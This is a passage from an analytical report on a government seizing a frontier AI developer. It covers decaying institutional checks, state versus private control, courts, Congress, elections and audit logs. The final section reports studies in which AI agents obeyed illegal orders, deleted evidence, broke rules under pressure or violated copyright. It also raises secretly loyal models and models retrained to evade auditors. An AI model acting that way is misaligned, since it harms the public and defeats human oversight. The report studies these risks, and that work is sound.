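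Under the formula, a delay of this kind can greatly raise the chance of reversal. In the table's worst case, where r = 0.2 and d = 0.4, the chance of eventual reversal is 39%. If officials needed six months before they could use the developer against any of the checks, those checks would keep their full strength for that time, and the chance would rise to 82%. With a one-month delay, it would be 50%.

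The length of the delay would depend on what the incumbent wanted to do. Kapoor and colleagues describe society as a whole, but an incumbent might need only one small office. A few dozen analysts with access to stored conversations could start searching for opposition organisers within days. Intelligence agencies can also adopt new models quickly. The National Security Agency reportedly adopted Claude Mythos Preview about a week after its announcement. Replacing thousands of tax auditors or election workers would take far longer, so the recovery paths that depend on large numbers of officials would probably survive longest.

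Slow adoption affects the other side too. A court that takes two years to approve new software must defend its email with old tools in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues see existing institutions as an important source of stability but think they need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

### If AI speeds up AI research

All of these estimates depend on AI continuing to improve at roughly its current pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. People and institutions would not speed up to match. The paper illustrates this by compressing the events of the past century into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum.

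If technology advanced ten times faster, the 55 days of the steel case would bring as much technical change as a year and a half does now. The government could be using different models by the time officials had to comply with a court order about the old ones. AI could help judges read and draft faster, but notice periods, hearings and elections would still follow their usual schedules.

This would raise d in the formula and leave r about the same. If d rose from 0.1 to 1, the chance of eventual reversal would fall from 86% to 18%. That is an extreme case, because a tenfold increase in research speed would not make offices reorganise or factories build robots ten times faster. Slow adoption would help the incumbent's opponents more than it does today, unless AI also took over the work of adopting AI.

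Technical leads could change even more. If every developer had AI researchers, the followers would speed up along with the leader, and today's three-month lag might shrink to days. But a government that controlled the first developer to automate its research could keep the AI researchers for itself. If that developer's progress became ten times faster while everyone else's pace stayed the same, within half a year its three-month lead would grow to nearly five years of progress at today's pace. Open-weight models would then offer opponents very little protection against the government's hacking.

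The 34% estimate for a government-led project was for this same moment, when AI first speeds up AI research tenfold. Officials may have their strongest reasons to take control of a developer at a time when courts and voters would have the least time to reverse the takeover.

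## Is an AI developer safer in private hands?

A frontier developer's chief executive could also use its models to take power, so keeping the government out might only change who ends up entrenched. Some people who fear a takeover by an executive want the state to control the developer, since a president at least has to win elections.

### The case for state control

Nobody elects the head of an AI company. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, argued that a supplier that sets limits stricter than the law takes decisions away from voters (Fortune, 2026). He warned of a "corporatocracy" in which executives control US foreign policy. Anduril sells weapons to the Pentagon, but people with no such interest make the same argument. On his podcast EconTalk (2026), Russ Roberts compared AI to a nuclear warhead. If a private company built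 a better warhead than the government had, few people would let it withhold the weapon because it disapproved of a war.

Roberts's guest, Dean Ball, was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He condemned the punishment of Anthropic but saw "some truth" in the complaint that the company was setting public policy through a contract. He thought that if its two prohibitions mattered so much, Anthropic should have refused to sell the government anything until Congress wrote them into law.

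In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants to take the companies away from their owners, and calls AI a "weapon of mass destruction" in the hands of oligarchs. He writes that people outside the companies cannot tell whether talk of human extinction is a sincere warning or a way to raise share prices. He also attacks a bill Anthropic drafted that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. But it is fair to complain that a company is helping to write the rules it would have to follow.

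In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman calls ownership of AI a "sovereignty question" and proposes using the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying for them. That plan would conflict with the Fifth Amendment's requirement of just compensation.

Companies have internal checks on their leaders, but these can fail quickly. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned to the job within five days. At Meta, the other shareholders cannot remove Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls most of the votes.

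In *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, argues that if a company built AGI, the system would by default obey either the chief executive or whoever the company's rules put in charge. A chief executive could outwit the directors, collude with them or start ignoring them, perhaps with the help of secretly loyal AI. Even if the rules held, the largest shareholders would have the final say, and they are a tiny part of society.

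Public bodies also have to disclose more. Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, and many agencies have inspectors general who investigate them from inside. Some state laws make AI developers publish safety information, and listed companies must warn investors about risks, but a citizen cannot demand a private developer's internal emails.

*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post from March 2025, argues that state control could also improve safety by reducing the number of AGI projects, leaving fewer chances for someone to release a dangerous system recklessly or use one for an attack. Governments may also be more patient than companies. The post reaches no firm verdict, because state control could concentrate power in dangerous hands and start a more hostile race between countries. The safety benefit of state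 control comes mostly from having fewer projects, which a government could also achieve by licensing a single private company.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes the most attractive version of public ownership. The government would take over the two companies only after they failed financially, so the takeover would look little like a seizure. It would then run their research as national laboratories under congressional oversight, and local or regional utilities would run the computing. The models could be open and free of advertising. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories, though none competes with the leading American developers.

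### The case against

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that political control of an industry ends up serving politicians and insiders. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set US airline routes and fares. President Carter asked the economist Alfred Kahn to fix the board, but Kahn found it so protective of existing airlines that he helped abolish it. More recently, the Trump administration used its golden share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer expects officials with similar power over an AI company to interfere with its models' outputs.

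He also points to Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and a talk-show host's remarks about Trump. This example supports the fear of political interference, but it also weakens the case for private ownership as a safeguard, because the broadcasters Carr threatened were privately owned.

Thierer's other main objection is that nationalisation would slow innovation, which would be bad for the economy but might limit entrenchment.

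Ball is more worried about secrecy and monopoly. In June 2026, as he prepared to join OpenAI, he said that a government monopoly on frontier AI could lead to "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, whoever was president. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* records his concern that intelligence agencies would run most of the voluntary testing set up that month, under classified rules. Officials could then restrict models that the public did not know existed. Ball compares society to a computer with millions of processors, all working out how to respond to a new technology. He thinks decisions get worse when about 20 officials, most with little background in AI, improvise them in private. Ball now has a financial interest in private AI, but he was already making similar arguments in March.

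Secrecy also weakens the argument from disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records, so the public might learn less about a developer after it moved into a defence or intelligence agency. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and even they learned very little about it. Vice President Harry Truman did not know about it until President Roosevelt died. The congressional oversight that Schneier and Sanders want would depend on Congress knowing what the laboratories were doing.

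### A company has a government above it

MacAskill argues that a company is less likely than a government to use AGI to take over the world. The company's government starts with far more military power, can monitor its work, and can seize it if it becomes too powerful. Nobody within the country has that kind of power over a government running its own project. According to Forethought, other countries might still restrain that government by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips.

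Inside a democracy the difference is smaller, because a government is not a single person. When the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, he returned them, even though he had an army and the steel companies did not. If courts and legislators still have real power, they can overrule the president on matters the law assigns to them. But leaving a developer in private hands keeps the president among the people who can stop its chief executive, whereas a president who controls the developer has to be stopped by others. On the other hand, voters can remove a president but not a chief executive.

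MacAskill himself concludes that a government-led project would be better if the first AGI project were likely to become a world government, because democracies have experience governing political power and companies do not. He also expects a government to take over a successful private project anyway, in a hurry and without foreign partners. He holds these views tentatively and does not claim that government leadership is better overall.

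Ball starts from much the same fact but leans toward the opposite conclusion. On EconTalk, he said that private companies lack "the monopoly on legitimate violence", and that he has trouble trusting a president with AI when Congress is weak and courts need the executive to enforce their rulings. He added that he might feel differently if it were 1923. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well the other branches would restrain a president who controlled the developer.

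The government's power over a company is useless if the company decides how the government uses it. The East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, began conquering large parts of India in the 1750s. Many members of Parliament owned its shares. Parliament passed laws to supervise it in 1773 and 1784, but took over its territories only in 1858, after a huge rebellion. The British state could overrule the company all along, but took a century to do so fully. It then ruled India itself, and Indians could not vote it out either.

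An American case suggests that influence over a president can disappear quickly. Elon Musk, whose companies included the AI developer xAI, spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election and then led a cost-cutting programme for Donald Trump's White House. When they fell out in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk's money had bought him access, but Trump still controlled the government. A president might find it much harder to break with a developer whose models ran the tax agency and the army's computers, especially if those models were loyal to the developer's chief executive.

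A government can control a company without owning it. Montesinos controlled Peru's main television channels this way, and China controls most of its AI companies this way. By Ball's account, the US government gave only about 90 minutes' notice of the Fable 5 ban. The Cairo Review predicts that American developers will come to resemble defence contractors, which remain private but depend on the state.

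Bostrom describes that dependence among weapons makers. The Pentagon has great power over them because it is the main customer for advanced weapons. It also grants security clearances and places its own staff in their factories. A developer in that position might still refuse an illegal request, but only if its managers were willing to risk the business. If a president could count on those managers to obey, formal ownership would add little to the president's control.

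### Four arrangements

Who could stop a power grab depends on how many developers there are as well as who owns them. This table compares four arrangements, assuming the courts and Congress still work.

| Arrangement | Who could stop a chief executive? | Who could stop an incumbent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several private developers | The government, staff and rivals with similar models | Courts, Congress, voters and developers that refuse | If one refuses, another may accept |
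| One private leader | The government and staff | Courts, Congress, voters and the company, if it refuses | No rival has similar models |
| One national project | The president, Congress and staff | Courts, Congress, voters, staff and foreign governments | The same person may command the AI and the army |
| A coalition project or a widely held company | Member governments or shareholders, and staff | The domestic checks, plus foreign partners | The host country may seize the computers |

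In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill models a version of the coalition project on Intelsat, an organisation through which governments jointly built a satellite network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI and agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

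The United States would have 52% of the shares, enough to win any ordinary vote. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI, when to deploy it and when to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The US government would therefore need the support of at least five of its eight partners. These rules would constrain a president who wanted to retrain the AI to be personally loyal.

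But MacAskill's draft treaty includes only the first requirement, two-thirds of the votes. Companies could buy some of the 23% of shares set aside for later members, but would get no votes with them. If companies bought all 23%, and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions alone unless it also had to win over the other founders.

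The project would also have physical safeguards. Half of its data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country could shut them down with kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. But half of the computers would still be in the United States, where soldiers could enter the buildings. The project would also have to unlock the weights to run the model, which might let someone copy them.

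Foreign partners might not want to use these powers to protect Americans. Japan or Germany would have strong reasons to stop a US president from threatening them, but less reason to risk a crisis over the surveillance of an American opposition party. They might even accept the surveillance in return for continued access to the AI. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, says the Fable 5 ban shocked Europe. The ban gave allies a reason to want a share of control over American AI, but that reason concerns their own access to it. MacAskill's treaty would give Americans some protection by stopping the project from making its AI loyal to any one person or country.

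Bostrom instead proposes wide private ownership under an "open global investment" model. People and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more AGI companies. The US government could still regulate the companies and block dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalise them. The companies could also place data centres abroad. Several countries might each hold a digital key, and the data centres would stop working unless enough of those countries kept sending approval. Bostrom hopes that the company and the government could each veto the other, and that wealthy and powerful shareholders would resist a seizure that threatened their investments.

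Bostrom also challenges the idea that a US national project would be more democratic, since it would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. By his rough estimate, it would distribute influence even more unequally than the world's stock ownership does, with a Gini coefficient of 0.96 against 0.90–0.92 (0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything). But both figures are close to 1, so share ownership would still leave most people with very little say.

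Shareholders might protect the company's value without protecting anyone's political rights. If a president offered the company a large contract to search users' conversations, shareholders might gain by agreeing. Promises not to nationalise could also make it harder to stop a chief executive who was trying to take power. Bostrom leaves the government free to shut down development, which reduces this problem, but a president could also threaten a shutdown to make the company cooperate.

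### One developer or several

Suppose a president asks three leading developers for help with an abuse of power, and each has a 40% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is 78%, so competition makes it easier to find a willing supplier. But the chance that all three agree is only about 6%. If there were only one developer, the president would have a 40% chance of getting its help, and with it control of the country's only frontier models.

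Having several developers protects well against exclusive access, but does little to prevent uses that need only one willing supplier, such as sorting stolen messages. The advantage is smaller if a single threat, such as a ban on federal contracts, could frighten all the developers at once.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* similarly concludes, tentatively and with the caveat that this is very uncertain, that combining Western projects would probably do more harm than good by concentrating power. The safety case for a single project is serious, since a developer without close rivals could pause at a dangerous moment. MacAskill is willing to accept a monopoly for that reason, but only if several governments share control of it.

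State control and monopoly are separate dangers. State control can remove a company's ability to refuse the government, and it gives AI to someone who already commands soldiers and prosecutors. A monopoly, whether public or private, removes the rival models that others could use to defend themselves. An incumbent would gain little exclusive power from a public laboratory that published its models and competed with several private developers, but could gain almost as much from a private monopoly run by the president's ally as from a national project.

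An incumbent who seized one of today's developers would still face competition from the others, and would have a reason to weaken them. The public might see each forced merger or restriction on a rival as ordinary security or industrial policy, but together these measures could leave the country with only one frontier developer, run by the president.

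## Which courts, legislatures and voters could still act after a seizure?

A court, legislature or election offers a way to recover from a seizure only if the incumbent controls none of the steps involved. Whether each can still act therefore depends on what it needs from the executive, which might be obedience, information, money, staff or software.

### Who carries out a judgment?

Federal judges could order a president to give a developer back, but they have no police of their own to enforce the order. The US Marshals Service, which enforces federal court orders, is part of the Justice Department and answers to the attorney general, whom the president can dismiss. Courts also rely largely on federal prosecutors to bring criminal contempt cases, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. A statute requires the marshals to carry out court orders, so a president who told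 them not to would be breaking the law. Some marshals might disobey the president, but the court would be depending on them to do so.

Judges enforce their orders mainly by holding those who disobey in contempt. Criminal contempt punishes people for defying an order, and a president can pardon them. Civil contempt pressures people to comply, usually through a daily fine or detention that lasts until they do, and a pardon does not end it. The Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo searched thousands of cases and found more than 80 opinions in which a court held a federal agency or its officials in contempt. Judges tried to fine an agency in only 12 cases, and appeals courts consistently blocked the fines, according to The Regulatory Review's *Achieving Agency Compliance* (2017). It is unclear whether judges may fine agencies at all, because nobody can sue the government for money without its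 consent. A contempt finding still embarrasses officials, which deters those who care about their reputations.

One such dispute was over control of a shipping line, whose owners sued in the 1940s to recover shares that they said they had given the government only as security for a debt. They won, but officials would not hand over the shares. In 1951 an appeals court held several officials in contempt, including Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary who seized the steel mills a year later. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a majority of the Supreme Court found grounds to delay the punishment, and the two sides then settled. Justice Jackson objected that the "evil influence of such an example will be increased by delay". The same administration returned the steel mills the day the steel companies won, but the shipping line's owners never got as clear a result.

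Penalties on individuals have worked faster. In February 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota told a government lawyer to pay $500 a day until officials complied with an order the judge had issued nine days earlier. They complied the next day, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Another Minnesota judge ordered the acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to appear in person unless the agency released a detainee, and cancelled the hearing after the release (*Tobay Robles v. Noem Supplemental Order*, 2026). The Justice Department is fighting these penalties. In March it told an appeals court that government lawyers do not "personally guarantee the agency's compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Says Its Lawyers Can’t Guarantee Agency Follows Court Orders* (2026).

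Courts could enforce their orders without the marshals. In *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive*, Noll (2025) lists personal fines, loss of legal immunity and professional discipline as penalties that do not depend on the executive, and argues that judges could appoint their own deputies if the marshals refused to act. Just Security's *When the Executive Defies the Judiciary* adds that judges can bar government lawyers from a case, rule for the other side by default, or appoint someone else to carry out an order that a party disobeys.

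These powers might be useful against a quiet takeover. If a president had taken Anthropic's two special shares, a judge might declare that they belonged to their previous owners again, without needing any official's signature. But the restored directors would still have to get past the guards at the data centre. Just Security warns that deputies appointed by a court could face an armed standoff with federal officers.

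Cloud companies might be easier for courts to constrain, because a private company with money to lose has strong reasons to obey a judge. A court could order a cloud company to stop running the seized models or to preserve their logs, though the president could threaten to cancel the company's federal contracts.

### How often have officials disobeyed?

The fullest count of government disobedience of court orders covers immigration habeas cases, in which detained people challenge their detention. Pompilio (2026) reports in *1,444 Cases* that judges have documented the government failing to follow their orders in 1,444 of these cases since January 2025, up from 300 on a list published in April. A person checks each case before adding it, but the count includes both trivial failures, such as a missing court filing, and serious ones, such as moving a detainee out of a district after a judge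 had forbidden it.

People filed 31,357 habeas suits between October 2025 and March 2026 alone, according to TRAC, which compiles federal court records. The known violations therefore affect fewer than 5% of cases. The true share is probably higher, since nobody has read every file. When a New Jersey judge made the government report its own violations, it found 52 across 547 cases, or about one for every ten cases, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

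A ruling against a seizure would be more like an order that blocks a presidential policy. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) describes an Associated Press review of lawsuits against the administration's policies during its first 15 months. District judges found that the administration had violated an order in 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which a court had at least temporarily blocked a policy. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations over the full terms of other recent presidents.

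Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits, and higher courts sided with the administration in nearly half. One conservative lawyer described the administration's record as "generally complying, appealing and winning". Of the judges who found violations, 22 were Democratic appointees and seven were Republican appointees.

In about seven of every eight of these lawsuits, no judge found that the administration had disobeyed a court order. But an incumbent who wanted to keep a developer would have to defy only the court that ruled against the seizure.

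Officials can also defy a court successfully by acting quickly. On 15 March 2025, Judge James Boasberg ordered the administration not to transfer groups of Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador. Two planeloads left anyway, and the migrants spent months in prison there. The administration denies breaking the order. In late September 2026, the full D.C. Circuit was still considering whether Boasberg could continue his contempt inquiry, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). One of its judges said the case was about whether courts are "at the mercy of the executive". Officials could copy a developer's model weights within hours, and a ruling 18 months later would not recover every copy.

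A court can easily find out whether ICE has released a detainee, but it would have much more trouble checking whether a department had deleted users' conversations or stopped running a copied model. Parrillo (2019) found that the central problem for judges in compliance cases is finding out why an agency is falling short and whether it could do more.

Many judges no longer presume, as they usually have, that officials act honestly. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025, since updated) lists 90 cases, not counting the wave of habeas cases, in which courts distrusted what the government told them. A sceptical judge can demand proof, but would then need experts who could inspect the developer's systems without relying on its managers.

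### A developer that pays its own way

Most agencies need new money each year, so a majority in either chamber of Congress can end many government programmes by refusing to fund them. But a seized developer would have income from its customers. If the government made it part of a department, officials would normally have to pay that income into the Treasury and ask Congress for money to run the developer. If the government kept it as a company and held its shares, the developer could spend its own revenue without asking Congress. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac operated this way for years after the government took control of them in 2008 and bailed them out.

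To cut off a self-funding developer, Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the Democrats won about 255 House seats and at least 54 in the Senate in November 2026. From January they will be able to block a department's budget, but they will be about 35 representatives and up to 13 senators short of overriding a veto, even if their democratic socialists and moderates all vote together.

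Congress would still have some leverage over a seized developer that had its own revenue. Legislators could withhold money for something else the president wanted until he returned the company. The developer might also need public money to train its next model if customers left after the seizure. But a president who could not get that money lawfully might look for another source.

In December 2015, Venezuela's opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly. The Supreme Tribunal, which the government had filled with its allies, declared the Assembly's acts void, and in 2016 it let President Nicolás Maduro seek approval for his budget from the court instead of the Assembly. His government also received the state oil company's revenue, so it could pay its soldiers without the legislature's cooperation.

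Congress can subpoena documents and testimony, but it may struggle to enforce a subpoena against an official who ignores it. Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute the official, but the department may decline. Congress can also sue, which can take years. Each chamber claims the power to arrest people itself, though neither has used it since the 1930s. A committee would more easily get evidence from people and companies outside the government, such as engineers who had resigned or the cloud company that ran the models.

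Secrecy would make all of this harder. Officials can limit briefings on the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders, and those leaders may not have staff who understand the technology. A member who learned of an abuse could still disclose it in an official proceeding without the executive's help, because the Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing.

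The House can impeach a president by a simple majority, without help from any other official. Removal then takes two-thirds of the senators voting, and the Senate has never convicted a president. Conviction would need votes from the president's own party, and the developer's hacking tools might be able to reach some of those senators' private messages.

### Who counts the votes?

A government that controls a developer could sway voters' opinions more easily than it could change the vote count. A popular assistant can give slanted answers to the whole country at once. States run American elections, and roughly 10,000 counties, cities and towns do most of the work, including counting the ballots. Most ballots are on paper, so officials can recount them by hand even if someone has hacked the machines.

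In January 2021 President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than his margin of defeat there. Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, refused. Trump could not dismiss him, because Georgia's voters had elected him. Even if Raffensperger had agreed, Trump would have needed to overturn the results in at least two other close states to deny Joe Biden an Electoral College majority.

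Suppose an incumbent has to corrupt the count in three states, and each state's officials have a 30% chance of agreeing to help, independently of the others. The chance that all three agree is under 3%. If one state decides the election, as Florida did in 2000, the chance is 30%. Decentralised vote counting is therefore a much better defence against an incumbent overturning a clear defeat than a very close one.

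The states' decisions may not be independent either. Officials from the same party might all yield to the same threat. If thousands of counties used the seized developer's models to check signatures or remove names from voter rolls, the president could interfere with many counties' elections by changing one system. Counties could avoid this by using a different supplier and keeping people in charge of the final decisions.

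The federal government has also put pressure on states. It sued Oregon for its voter rolls, and in February 2026 the judge wrote that he could no longer take the government's stated intentions at face value. Homeland Security officials tried to make disaster grants depend on cooperation over immigration, and a judge accused them of trying to "bully the states". Governors have their own police and normally command their National Guard, but a president can take command of Guard units. The Trump administration did this with troops from California and Texas to deploy them to Portland, and a judge called the move a "direct contravention" of her order.

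States can push back, partly by suing. In the spring of 2026, California and 15 other states were in court over school mental health grants. If a president seized an AI developer and its shareholders accepted a good price, they would not sue, but a state might be willing to if the government had obtained its residents' conversations with the developer's AI.

### Hungary and Venezuela

In April 2026, Hungary's voters removed Viktor Orbán, who had spent 16 years weakening the checks on his power. His party had rewritten the constitution, put its allies on the Constitutional Court and gained influence over much of the press. Its electoral rules heavily favoured the largest party, and in 2022 they gave Orbán's party more than two-thirds of the seats for 54% of the vote. In 2026 the same rules favoured Péter Magyar's party because it was the largest. Magyar became prime minister on 9 May and,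 according to *Will Hungary's Liberation From Orbán Lead to Lasting Democratization?* (Szijarto, 2026), now has a supermajority.

What Orbán had built in Hungary survived his election defeat. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, thinks repairing the damage is harder than defeating him, partly because he left traps for his successor. *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that by the end of November the new government had removed the country's president and forced out the head of the Constitutional Court, and it describes Magyar as using tools that Orbán built. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary’s New Government Doing?*, is more optimistic and sees a government rebuilding democracy with conviction. A president who inherited a seized AI developer would be similarly tempted to use it before giving it up.

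Venezuelan voters were unable to remove Nicolás Maduro through the presidential election of July 2024. An electoral council run by his allies declared him the winner without publishing detailed results. Opposition volunteers collected printed tallies from more than 80% of the voting machines and put them online. These showed the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, with about two-thirds of the vote. But the Supreme Tribunal confirmed Maduro's victory, the army stayed loyal to him, and he remained in office until US forces captured him in January 2026.

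The Venezuelan tallies showed the public who had won, but soldiers and officials did not obey the winner, whereas in Hungary they did. The two countries differ in many other ways, including Hungary's membership of the European Union, so the comparison cannot show which difference was decisive. But it does suggest that a local count protects voters only if the security forces accept the result. In the United States, a president's term ends at noon on 20 January whether or not the president agrees, which gives soldiers a clear date to stop taking that president's orders.

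### Who hires the auditor?

Inspectors general investigate federal departments from inside, but the president appoints those at the largest departments and can remove them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A judge later ruled that this was unlawful but did not reinstate them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, is more independent. The president appoints its head for 15 years, after congressional leaders recommend candidates, but cannot dismiss that person.

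A seized developer might produce millions of pages of logs a day, so even independent auditors would need AI to read them. If they used the developer's models, the managers being audited could retrain those models to overlook problems. An open-weight model on the auditors' own computers could do much of the reading, though it might miss a hidden loyalty in the developer's models.

Officials would also have to let the auditors in. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes several laws that would make it harder to keep them out. The first would require comprehensive logs of government AI use and treat them as federal records, so destroying them would be illegal. In the earlier tax-audit example, the combined logs would show that officials had picked out opposition donors. Federal records are not automatically public, and classified logs would stay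 secret. The law would also have to cover a developer that legally remained a private company. Since whoever ran the developer could alter its logs, another branch of government would need its own copy, recorded as the models ran.

A second proposal is for software to report suspicious AI behaviour automatically to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves intelligence surveillance. The chief justice chooses that court's judges, so it passes part of the dependence test. But it normally hears only the government's side, and it approved the phone-records programme that Snowden exposed. Officials might also switch the reporting off. The outside body could guard against this by expecting a daily report and investigating whenever one didn't arrive.

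Forethought also wants whistleblowers in national security agencies to be able to go directly to Congress. Under existing procedures, an agency head can obstruct them. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general judged the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence kept it from Congress for weeks. Direct access would help less in an office where AI had replaced most of the people who might complain, which is one reason to have automatic reports as well.

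Forethought also proposes giving legislators and judges AI training, custom tools and technical advisers, and giving the Government Accountability Office more capacity to audit AI used in national security. These measures would help only if the tools came from a supplier the incumbent did not control.

Forethought acknowledges that some rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, which could put the country at a disadvantage if a foreign rival moved faster. It also argues that Congress could attach such rules to the defence and intelligence bills it must pass every year, and that an opposition majority would have more reason to try. The midterm elections have now produced such a majority. But a president who already relied on a seized developer would have a strong motive to veto a bill containing them, so Congress has a better chance of passing these rules before a seizure than after.

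### What each institution needs from the executive

This table ranks the institutions roughly from least to most dependent on the executive.

| Institution | What it needs from the executive |
|---|---|
| State and local election officials | Nothing to count the votes, but officials and soldiers must obey the winner |
| State governments | Little, though they want federal grants and the president can take over their Guard |
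| Congress, through impeachment | Evidence, and officials who obey the successor |
| Congress, through funding | Officials who stop spending, and a developer that needs the money |
| Federal courts | Officials who obey, marshals who enforce, and honest information |
| Congressional investigators and the GAO | Documents, access to systems and sometimes prosecutors |
| Inspectors general | Their jobs, as well as all their access |

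A court could act within weeks of a seizure, as the Supreme Court did in the steel case, but it would need the president's own officials to obey it. Voters depend less on those officials but would take longer to act. If a president seized a developer in April 2027, the next presidential inauguration would be 21 months away. If the checks lost half their strength every seven months, as in the slower of the two earlier examples, they would have an eighth of that strength left by then.

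An early ruling could still help the slower institutions, even if the president ignored it. A temporary order against searching users' conversations would give engineers a legal reason to refuse, and cloud companies a reason to ask their lawyers before helping. Voters would also learn, well before the election, that a judge had found that the president was breaking the law.

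## Which safeguards in the models, the staff or the outside world would still work?

Besides courts, legislatures and voters, other safeguards might restrain a government that has seized an AI developer. The developer's models might refuse to help, its engineers might leave, and rival companies or foreign governments might obstruct the government. As with the public institutions, the question is whether the incumbent can make these safeguards fail.

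### AI that follows the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes government jobs should obey the people they work for only within the law. It calls an agent without that limit an "AI henchman" and compares it to the "bad man" whom the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in 1897, who obeys the law only when the penalties for breaking it outweigh the benefits. A human official who thinks this way still has to fear prison, but an AI henchman would hold back only if its boss might get into trouble.

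O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a state prison warden who fakes a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a civil rights law that applies to any "person" who violates constitutional rights. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the software is not a person and the state is immune. They would therefore keep AI agents out of such jobs unless the agents reliably follow the law, much as the FBI turns away people with serious criminal convictions.

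Law has some advantages over ethics as a guide for models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI*, law comes from a small set of recognised sources, such as constitutions and statutes, and has established ways to settle disputes about its meaning. But settling them can take months, and somebody has to interpret the law in the meantime. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order that made the president's and the attorney general's views of the law binding on executive-branch employees. A model trained to accept those views would carry out illegal orders that either of them had called legal, until a court ruled against the president.

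O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress could fund government AI agents only if officials first proved, by a set method, that the agents follow the law. They think the rule would be constitutional but list as an open question whether it would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law. The rule would also constrain a seized developer less if the developer covered its costs from its own revenue.

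Many models do not yet follow the law reliably. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers gave AI agents illegal instructions from a company's chief executive, such as deleting incriminating messages, and ran the scenario ten times with each model. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, and xAI's Grok-4 obeyed half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 always refused, and in some runs it tried to warn other employees or the authorities. Developers have since replaced several of these models.

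Ordinary workplace pressure can be enough to make a model break rules. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for a company. Financial incentives and demands from managers each caused many violations, and writing the rule into the assistant's instructions did not reliably prevent them. Stating the penalty could even increase violations, because it let a model weigh the fine against the gain.

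*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that open-weight models chose far more copyrighted material when users told them to ignore legal constraints, while proprietary models changed less. Telling models to respect copyright sharply reduced violations. People who did the same tasks with no mention of copyright performed about as badly as the proprietary models, but they beat every model once the researchers told them to comply. None of these experiments involved a government, but in a government office the incumbent's appointees would write the instructions.

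### Claude as one of the "many hands"

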